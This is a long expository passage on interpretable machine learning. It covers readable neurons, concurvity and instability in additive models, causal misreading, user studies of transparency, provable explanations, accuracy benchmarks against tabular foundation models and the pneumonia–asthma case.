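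Researchers at Anthropic reached similar conclusions by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to questions about two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Guide Labs also looked at outputs, so its failure to find a pattern may be partly due to how it translated neurons into tokens.

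### What readable neurons would change

If these findings hold up, they weaken one argument for special designs. A developer would not need to train a language model around a list of concepts just to get meaningful parts, because an ordinary model would already have them, with no loss of capability. Neurons can also serve some of the same purposes. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as directions found by training, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

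But a model can be hard to read if each of its neurons is readable but many are active at once. After removing the weakest activity, Tigges and colleagues still had 320 active neurons in each layer for every token. In a 40-layer model, explaining one token would mean reading 12,800 neurons, compared with at most 160 concepts in Steerling. The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons.

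A neuron's description is also a post-hoc explanation, even though the neuron itself is part of the computation. Someone wrote it after training, based on texts that activated the neuron, and it may be wrong for other texts. This is a serious limitation for safety research, which originally aimed in part to anticipate problems, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully reverse-engineering networks, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on uses such as monitoring models and investigating bad behaviour. Readable neurons can help with that work even if no one interprets the whole model.

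The case for a concept bottleneck is strongest when the list of concepts is short and someone will use it. A doctor can check ten findings on an X-ray and correct the wrong ones, which isn't possible with a collection of neurons, even if each is clearly labelled. A general language model with a bottleneck needs tens of thousands of concepts and an unreadable residual, and the 2026 findings make its advantage over an ordinary network much less certain.

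## Checking whether a fitted model can be read correctly

A person can read every curve of an additive model accurately and still draw the wrong conclusions. Two related features may have curves that cancel each other out, or a curve may reflect how doctors treated patients instead of how the disease works. Accuracy on held-out cases does not reveal these faults. An analyst has to centre the curves and purify any pair terms, then check for each fault separately.

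| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Concurvity | Two features' contributions rise and fall together, or cancel out | Merge or drop features, or penalise correlated curves |
| Several equally good sets of curves | Curves change shape when the analyst refits the model | Show the range of curves, not just one |
| Too much to read | Readers cannot predict the model's output from its graphs | Use fewer and simpler graphs |
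| Causal misreading | A curve contradicts subject knowledge, or nothing shows at all | Find out how the data arose, or run an experiment |
| Poor use in practice | Users repeat the model's mistakes | Ask for their own estimate first and flag unusual cases |

### Curves that cancel out

Suppose two models of heart disease use the same two blood-pressure readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, taken a minute apart and standardised so that 0 is average. One model fits the curves 0.5*x*₁ and 0.5*x*₂, and the other fits 2*x*₁ and −*x*₂.

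| Patient | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| D (second reading mistyped) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The models nearly agree for the first three patients, so held-out accuracy could hardly distinguish them. But the second model's graph for *x*₂ slopes downwards, as if high blood pressure protected the heart. The graph represents that model correctly, and the typing error for patient D shows how badly such a model can fail when the readings disagree.

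Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant *c* and curves *g*, not all zero, such that for every case in the data

*c* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*ₚ(*x*ₚ) = 0

Adding any multiple of this sum to a fitted model leaves its predictions for those cases unchanged. If the two readings were always identical, *x*₁ − *x*₂ would be zero, and adding 1.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to the first model would give the second. Real features are rarely identical, but close dependence between them is enough to make the curves unstable.

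A model's contributions can be strongly correlated even when the raw features are not. In one test, Siems and colleagues made *x*₂ the absolute value of *x*₁, with *x*₁ equally likely to be positive or negative. The features were uncorrelated, but a neural additive model learned a curve for *x*₁ that nearly matched *x*₂, and the two contributions had a correlation of 0.92. The analyst should therefore check correlations between the contributions, *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), which is possible for any additive model.

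Siems and colleagues also add a penalty to the training error:

λ × average over all pairs of | Corr(*f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)) |

In the absolute-value test, the penalty brought the correlation down to −0.03 with little effect on accuracy. The penalty works only for models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural additive models. Users of boosting machines can measure the correlations but can't use the penalty to reduce them during training.

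In the blood-pressure example, the contributions have a correlation close to +1 in the first model and close to −1 in the second, so both models incur nearly the maximum penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by flattening one curve and giving the whole effect to the other, so the penalty does not favour sharing the effect between features. When Siems and colleagues used two identical features, the choice of which to keep was arbitrary. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the network usually kept that one. A flat curve in a penalised model may therefore mean only that another feature carries the same information.

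The penalty also reduces accuracy. Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with it and 60 without it on Californian house prices. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both features contributed little, and the curve for median income, which was mostly unrelated to the other features, barely changed. But the average error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Each penalised network was easier to read, but the networks still disagreed about which features mattered, with some relying on longitude and others on latitude.

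Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They created an outcome that depended mainly on the smaller of two closely related features. Strengthening the penalty lowered the correlation between the curves, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and each feature's separate effect was still unclear. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence. If two features measure the same thing, merging them is simpler, for example by averaging the two blood-pressure readings.

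### Equally accurate models with different curves

To see how firmly the data determine a curve, the analyst can refit the model on resamples. Each resample is a table of the same length as the original, with rows drawn at random with replacement, so some rows repeat and others are left out. After 50 or so refits, the analyst plots all the centred curves for a feature on one graph. If some rise where others fall, the data do not determine the direction of the effect there, and the analyst should show all the curves instead of one.

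Resampling shows how much the curves depend on the particular cases, but not how much they depend on the fitting method. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to the COMPAS data, three of which had AUROCs between 0.742 and 0.745. A greedy boosting machine, which always updates the most useful feature next, showed no effect of race, while a spline model showed a strong one. The risk predicted by the spline model also rose steeply with length of stay, but a method that favours flat curves found no effect of length of stay. Someone who chose the model with the highest AUROC would have picked the greedy boosting machine and might have concluded that the data contained no racial bias.

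A model can use racial differences even when its curve for race is flat, because greedy training can pick up the same information through a related feature such as postcode. Chang and colleagues compared the greedy version with an ordinary boosting machine at predicting income from census data. The greedy version's error was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. InterpretML's default now includes many greedy steps, so an analyst looking for bias should also fit the model with those steps switched off.

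A fitting method can also repeatedly produce the same false detail. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for intensive-care patients from a smooth blood-pressure curve, but tree-based models still learned a jump at 225. Refitting the trees on resamples might well reproduce that jump, whereas a spline would not. It is therefore worth comparing two methods with different tendencies, such as trees and splines, and asking a subject expert about any pattern that only one of them finds.

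Even the choice of features can be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues created an outcome that depended directly on three features, one of which was almost completely determined by a fourth. A neural additive model with the three true features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with the fourth feature gave 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit about equally well, so a good fit cannot show which features matter directly. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models to choose from. They add that a single stable model may be enough if the aim is only to automate a decision, since the user then needs predictable behaviour more than insight into the data.

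### More than a person can take in

A boosting machine can produce well over a hundred graphs. Even if every one is accurate, a reader may overlook the one that matters.

The shape of each curve also affects how hard it is to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves from three kinds of additive model. Across 144 graphs, the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Software can count kinks, so an analyst can find the most demanding graphs without running a study. However, the ratings measured how hard the graphs felt, not whether people understood them. All the participants had passed a graph-reading test, and the graphs had no labels showing what they represented. Smoothing away kinks is also risky because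 some reflect real patterns in the data.

Testing understanding directly is more informative. The analyst gives a colleague the graphs and ten cases, asks what the model predicts for each, and compares the answers with the model's actual predictions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which participants answered 83% of the warm-up questions about a simple artificial model correctly, but on the bicycle rentals even the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert reached only 65%. If colleagues fail the test, the analyst can reduce the number of terms, or show only the largest contributions to each prediction and accept that nobody will review the whole model.

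### Curves and causes

A stable, simple curve that describes the model well may describe the world poorly. In Chang and colleagues' intensive-care data, the predicted risk of death generally rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, and patients just above a threshold mostly get more aggressive care, which lowers their risk.

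Suppose patients with a value of 199 have a 20% risk of death, and patients with a value of 201 have a 15% risk because doctors treat them more aggressively. The model's prediction of 15% at 201 is correct as long as that practice continues. But a doctor who concluded that 201 is safer than 199 and withheld the more aggressive treatment would raise the risk to 20% or more.

Resampling cannot expose this mistake, because the dip is in the data and would reappear in every refit. A smoother model does not solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues' splines missed the dips, so the curve looked more natural, but it still did not estimate the effect of blood pressure on patients. Recognizing the mistake requires knowledge of the subject. A sudden change at a round number, or at the average used to fill in missing values, is a reason to ask how the data arose.

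A curve can be misleading even when it looks normal. In a model of income, the curve for years of education might rise smoothly partly because richer parents pay for more education and also help their children find jobs. Zhang and colleagues criticise papers that fit an additive model and then present its curves as facts about the real world. To estimate what would happen if someone changed a feature, an analyst needs an experiment, or a causal analysis with explicit assumptions about why people have the feature values they do.

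### Whether transparency improves decisions

All these checks concern the model, but a transparent model is useful only if people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on this. In its four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. The predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

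In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those shown the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, but they did not follow the model more closely than those shown the eight-feature black box. On average, participants in every group would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model's predictions.

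The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of transparency on correcting the three-bathroom price |
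|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much information that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the difference. So does a later analysis of the first two experiments, which found that people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw none.

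These experiments tested a quick task with people who had no special training, so the results may not apply to a doctor who uses the same model every day. Transparency can still help people find mistakes. The researchers used the formula to design the three-bathroom apartment, because they could see that the model would overvalue it. Someone who studies a model before its release has time to search for such cases, while a user with one case in front of them may not notice anything wrong.

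*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested an additive model with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Half of them saw the model's six curves. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the curves used it, compared with 60% of those who did not. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 rentals had a much larger effect, raising use from 51% to 74%. Participants who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 rentals instead of 116, but this could be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants who were shown the curves saw them only once, before the task began, so the study is weak evidence about people who can consult the curves for every case.

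Other studies suggest that the type of explanation and the task both matter. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. This finding should worry designers of prototype networks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports three experiments, with Siemens factory workers, medical participants and online workers. People generally performed better with explained AI than with unexplained AI, although the improvement in detecting disease was not statistically significant. The three experiments do not show whether a transparent model would do better than an explained black box.

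Experts can misread transparent models too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use SHAP and the additive models in InterpretML. It found that they often misused the tools and trusted the results too much, according to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). Yet developers seldom check for such errors, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates. That paper adds that experts can be very overconfident about methods they helped to design.

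Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest some simple precautions. The software can ask users for their own estimate before showing the prediction, warn them about unusual cases, and hide the model's details until they ask for them. An organisation should then test how people use the model and software together on cases where it knows the model is wrong, because average accuracy will not show whether people catch the model's mistakes.

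### Explanations with a guarantee

Reading a curve only at one person's own value can also mislead, because the curve may fall sharply nearby. Formal methods address this by finding a sufficient set of features. If those features keep the person's values, no change to the other features within a chosen range can reverse the decision. The full list of features is always sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set is the most useful explanation.

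Suppose a lender approves applicants who score zero or higher. The constant is −0.6, and the four contributions below bring one applicant's score to 1.0.

| Feature | Contribution | Lowest contribution in the range | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Payment history | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Income | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Account age | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

If debt stays fixed, the other three features can lower the score by at most 0.9, to 0.1. Debt alone is therefore sufficient. An older method starts with every feature fixed and frees them one by one as long as the decision remains safe. If it frees debt first, it cannot free anything else and returns the other three features. That set has no unnecessary member, but it is three times as large as the smallest one.

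In a general network, freeing one feature can change the effect of freeing another, so software looking for the smallest sufficient set of features may have to try every possible set. For 30 features, that means more than a billion sets, and each check is itself a hard computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) avoids this by using the additive form. Each feature's possible loss is independent of the others, so the software can calculate the losses separately and sort them. The smallest sufficient set always consists of the features with the largest losses, and the software only has to find how many it needs. By repeatedly halving the list, it can find that number for 30 features with about five checks.

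For a boosting machine without pairs, the possible losses can come straight from the tables of bins. A neural network's curve could dip between any two plotted points, so Bassan and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The table compares their method with the older one, which they ran once with the features in their listed order and once with the features ordered by how sensitive the prediction was to each.

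| Data | Average size: new method | Older, listed order | Older, by sensitivity | Average seconds: new method | Older, listed order | Older, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| FICO | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 146 | 250 |

The new method was slower on the FICO data but found much smaller sets. Bassan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a check at 1,000 evenly spaced points, which took five to seven seconds. The verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% for the FICO data. A plotted curve can therefore look complete but miss a dip that would reverse a decision.

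Interactions remove much of this advantage. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that once terms can combine several features, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is in the worst case as hard as it is for a general neural network. This holds even under some fixed limit on the number of features per term, but the paper does not prove it for terms limited to pairs.

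Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways around this. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets a free feature take a different value in every term that contains it. Suppose a feature that can be 0 or 1 appears in two terms. At 0 the terms contribute −2 and +3, and at 1 they contribute +3 and −2, so the total is always 1. The stricter test also includes the impossible combination of −2 and −2, and rejects the set because the total would be −4. Any set that passes is still sufficient under the original definition, but it may be larger than necessary. In tests on nine datasets with pair terms, this approach found the smallest sets on average for only four.

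The other way is to restrict the interactions so that the features fall into small separate groups. The software can then treat each group as a single feature and find the true smallest set. This gave smaller sets than the older methods on all nine datasets. For the FICO data, the average set contained 21% of the features, against at least 55% for the older methods. The features in a boosting machine with five pairs per feature would rarely split into such groups, so an analyst who wants these guarantees has to limit the pairs before fitting.

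The guarantee also depends on the curves. In the blood-pressure example, if each reading can move by one unit, the possible losses are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first model but 2 and 1 in the second. The second model may therefore need a larger sufficient set for the same patient and almost the same prediction. Most of the extra loss comes from the rare cases where one reading rises while the other falls, so it makes sense to deal with concurvity before computing sufficient sets.

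## Measuring what transparency costs in accuracy

A model that people can read correctly may still predict worse than a black box. The gap varies so much between datasets that analysts have to measure it on their own problem. Published benchmarks show how large a gap to expect and which readable models to try.

### Making the comparison fair

Both models need the same features for a fair comparison. If the black box receives 200 columns and the additive model only the 15 that an expert picked, the gap in accuracy reflects the missing columns as well as the additive model's restriction to curves. A feature that leaks the outcome can matter more than the type of model, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in their heart-attack screening study.

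Both models also need to be tested on the same held-out cases. Suppose a black box has AUROCs of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.82 on three splits, and a readable model has 0.79, 0.75 and 0.81. Each model's score varies by 0.06 across the splits, but the black box leads by 0.01 on every split. An analyst who tested the two models on different splits could find anything from a 0.07 lead for the black box to a 0.05 lead for the readable model.

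Tuning can also decide the result. The paper that introduced IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, reported that the model could outperform the explainable boosting machine, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found that the boosting machine was often better. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which prevented the boosting machine from using pair terms.

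The analyst should decide how much accuracy to give up before seeing any results, because almost any gap can look acceptable afterwards. A margin of 0.01 in AUROC allows up to ten more wrongly ordered pairs per thousand. If the estimated range for the gap is −0.002 to 0.006, the readable model passes. If the range is −0.01 to 0.03, the result is inconclusive, even though a standard test would find "no significant difference".

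One dataset is not enough to judge a method in general, but an average over several can also mislead. The figures below are invented.

| Dataset | Black box | Readable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.781 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.005 |
| E | 0.960 | 0.890 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.016 |

The readable model is within a margin of 0.01 on four of the five datasets, but it does so much worse on the fifth that the average gap exceeds the margin. Selbæk and Hammer's average gap of 0.017 could come from a similar spread, so a benchmark is most useful when it gives the result for every dataset.

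### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model and made 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means that a readable model can match a black box, though not necessarily on every dataset. Billa and colleagues note that the boosting machine and IGANN offered some of the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability in that study, but they are less convinced by its measure of interpretability, which gave decision trees a low score.

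*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers that used 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more cases and more features, although this advantage shrank over time. The results depend on how well both models were tuned in each paper. Boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), so an additive model that matches a network may still do worse than boosted trees.

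*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining loss can still matter. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and the black box has an AUROC of 0.90, a simple model with 90% of that improvement would have an AUROC of 0.86. It would wrongly order 40 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case.

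### Which readable model to enter

A comparison also depends on the choice of readable model. Billa and colleagues started with 450 public datasets, removed artificial and unsuitable ones, and kept 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tested twelve different methods, nine on the first group and seven on the second, with four used on both. They tuned each method for up to 50 rounds per setting.

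For numerical outcomes, the boosting machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, IGANN and a penalised polynomial regression formed the next group, ahead of decision trees, nearest neighbours and linear models. The scores of the boosting machine and symbolic regression did not differ significantly in a separate test, so a short formula may predict about as well as a set of graphs. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best when the researchers left a quarter of the outcome range out of training and tested the models on it.

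For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly. The other five methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict, from properties such as a dataset's size and linearity, how far one method would beat another. This usually worked for numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, it rarely did better than guessing the average difference every time.

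An analyst with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several readable models. Billa and colleagues did not test any black boxes, so their results cannot show how much accuracy an analyst loses by choosing a readable model. But they do show that a comparison will often exaggerate that loss if its only readable model is a linear regression or a single tree.

### TabArena and its ratings

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, had quality problems or did not represent a real prediction task. Some benchmarks had used the same name for versions of a dataset with different features or targets, so their scores could not be compared.

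The original leaderboard has 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine. Most models run with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and the organisers consulted the models' developers about which settings to try. The comparison between the boosting machine and strong black boxes is therefore fair.

TabArena uses Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

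1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A black box rated 100 points above the boosting machine should be more accurate in about 64% of comparisons. A lead of 200 points raises that to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Ratings can shift as new models join, so anyone quoting the boosting machine's place should give the date and its distance from the leader.

A win rate does not show the size of the wins. A black box that beat the boosting machine by 0.001 every time would have a large lead in the ratings, but few users would notice the difference. Before rejecting a readable model because of its rating, an analyst should compare the scores themselves, with a margin for negligible differences.

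The leaderboard also includes ensembles, which combine many differently tuned versions of one model. Averaging the probabilities from several additive models does not give another additive model, because contributions add up only on the log-odds scale. So for someone who needs readable curves, the rating of a single tuned boosting machine is a better guide than an ensemble's.

### What tabular foundation models changed

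In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees still performed well and that ordinary neural networks matched them when ensembled. On small datasets, the best models were tabular foundation models, which are networks that can predict from a new table without being trained on it. TabPFN, which Jia and colleagues use to choose interactions, is one of these models, and its developers train it on artificial tables.

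1. Software invents a random process that links some features to an outcome, and uses it to generate a table.
2. It hides the outcomes in some rows, and the network predicts them from the rest of the table.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors, then repeats the exercise with millions of other tables.

Given a bank's past loans, the trained network in effect averages the predictions of many possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit the loans well. This helps most when the bank has few past loans. The network's predictions can be misleading if real borrowers behave unlike anything in the artificial tables.

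The first version of TabPFN, from 2023, could handle about 1,000 rows. By November 2025, a later version led TabArena, according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs. The company's *TabPFN-3* reports that the next version accepts a million rows and, without tuning, outperforms every other model on TabArena, including tuned ensembles. In a benchmark by the consultancy AIMultiple, LimiX-2, a newer model, had an average AUROC of 0.855 on mixed tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows, compared with 0.834 for the best older method.

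These models are complete black boxes because they do not even produce a fitted model of the user's data that someone could try to read. They are also more accurate than earlier black boxes, so a readable model that used to match the best alternative may no longer do so.

### Predicting credit default

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 records each. TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on 13 of the 14. The mean gain was 0.0148 and the median 0.0099.

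TabPFN-3's gain over CatBoost, relative to CatBoost's score, was 0.2% on one dataset of 80,000 records and 5.9% on another of 100,000. CatBoost scored higher on a dataset of 307,511 records. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent, meaning that they differ by no more than 0.01.

They also ran the untuned models on smaller samples and on samples with fewer defaults. The table shows average AUROCs. Its rows cover different sets of loans, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row.

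| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets in full | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| 750 records from each of nine datasets | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default (six datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (same six) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression was far behind on the full datasets, but it nearly matched CatBoost with 750 records and was slightly better when defaults were very rare. The flexibility of boosted trees brings little benefit when there are too few examples to find complicated patterns. TabPFN-3 kept its lead in both situations because it had already learned from other tables.

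Logistic regression did better at predicting the overall default rate. A lender that sets interest rates or reserves needs to estimate the level of risk correctly as well as rank borrowers. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08. A lender can correct such errors by rescaling the predictions, which does not change the AUROC if the order of borrowers stays the same.

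The study did not include an additive model, so the gap of 0.05 between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression probably overstates the accuracy lost to transparency. On the LendingClub applications, the constrained xNN had become an additive model and recovered most of the accuracy that logistic regression lost. The comparison with CatBoost is also limited, because CatBoost had 20 rounds of tuning, a tenth of the number in TabArena. For tables with more than 99 features, the researchers also replaced the features with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. This may handicap trees, which split on one feature at a time, and it makes even a logistic regression hard to interpret.

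### Computing costs

Readable models can be slow to train. Billa and colleagues ran their tests on a single processor core, where boosting machines and IGANN needed ten to 100 times as much computation as simpler methods. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as one that builds an ordinary tree, but it produced smaller trees that were about as accurate. The researchers limited each final fit to 300 seconds, so the extra time matters mainly to organisations that retrain often or have very large tables.

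Tuning multiplies the computation needed for training. TabArena's procedure tests 201 settings on eight portions of the data, which means 1,608 fits for each training set. A foundation model avoids this repeated fitting but has to run a large network to make predictions. To speed up prediction, Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-2.5 into a small network or a set of trees that keeps most of its accuracy, as the company's *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report* describes. The converted model is still a black box.

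An additive model needs only one table lookup per term, so it can run on almost any device. Its owner also controls when it changes. Baesens and colleagues warn that a lender using an outside foundation model may have to pay licence fees, and may have to recheck the model whenever the supplier updates it.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must fall when a model becomes interpretable. The benchmarks support her on many tabular datasets, but they do not show that interpretability never reduces accuracy. The gap Selbæk and Hammer found suggests that an additive model without pairwise interaction terms loses 0.01 to 0.02 AUROC on average. If TabPFN-3's average gain over CatBoost applied to the same data, the loss against the newest black boxes would be about 0.03. None of these studies measured that loss directly, and pairwise terms might recover some of it.

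Interpretable models tend to lose little accuracy when a few meaningful features carry most of the information, because a more flexible model has little left to learn. Billa and colleagues found that all their methods performed similarly when one feature was strongly correlated with a numerical outcome.

Noise also limits how much more accurate a black box can be than an interpretable model. Suppose a complicated pattern divides patients into two equal groups, and only the black box can detect it. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other fall ill, the black box has an AUROC of 0.90, while a model that misses the pattern has 0.50. If the risks are 55% and 45%, the black box reaches only 0.55, so its advantage shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05 even though the pattern is just as complicated.

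*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* points out that additive models lose much more accuracy when the outcome depends on several features at once. For example, a machine might fail whenever an odd number of its three switches are on. If all eight combinations are equally common, knowing the positions of any two switches gives no information about failure. An additive model that includes every pairwise interaction would therefore do no better than guessing, whereas a tree that checks all three switches would always be right. That tree is also easy to read, so the failure of one type of readable model does not always justify using a black box.

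The choice of model can also matter less than the data. With 750 loan records, replacing logistic regression with TabPFN-3 raised the AUROC by 0.027. Increasing the sample to 30,000 records raised CatBoost's AUROC by 0.077, from 0.677 to 0.754. Better records can also help, and a readable model can expose faults in them, as the dip at 332 did in the intensive-care model. After repairing such a fault, an analyst should retrain both the readable model and the black box on the corrected data before comparing them again.

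## Reading and correcting a fitted model: two medical cases

A model can need correcting because its records are faulty, but also because it has learned a pattern that is true of the records and dangerous to act on. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home.

### How the asthma rule came to light

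The project's researchers had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a program that learned if-then rules from these records, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". The project's doctors wanted a death rate of only about 1% among the patients a model classified as low-risk. One set of rules achieved this, labelling 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died.

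Ambrosino and colleagues warned that the data came only from hospital inpatients. A model trained on such data learns the risk of dying under hospital care. Sending low-risk patients home assumes they would do just as well there.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned, from one of the project's datasets, that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The paper attributes this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment, which could have killed them.

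The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

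### Removing the rule from an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed these records using additive models of the kind that explainable boosting machines now fit. The table shows the results on the 4,352 test patients.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
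| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

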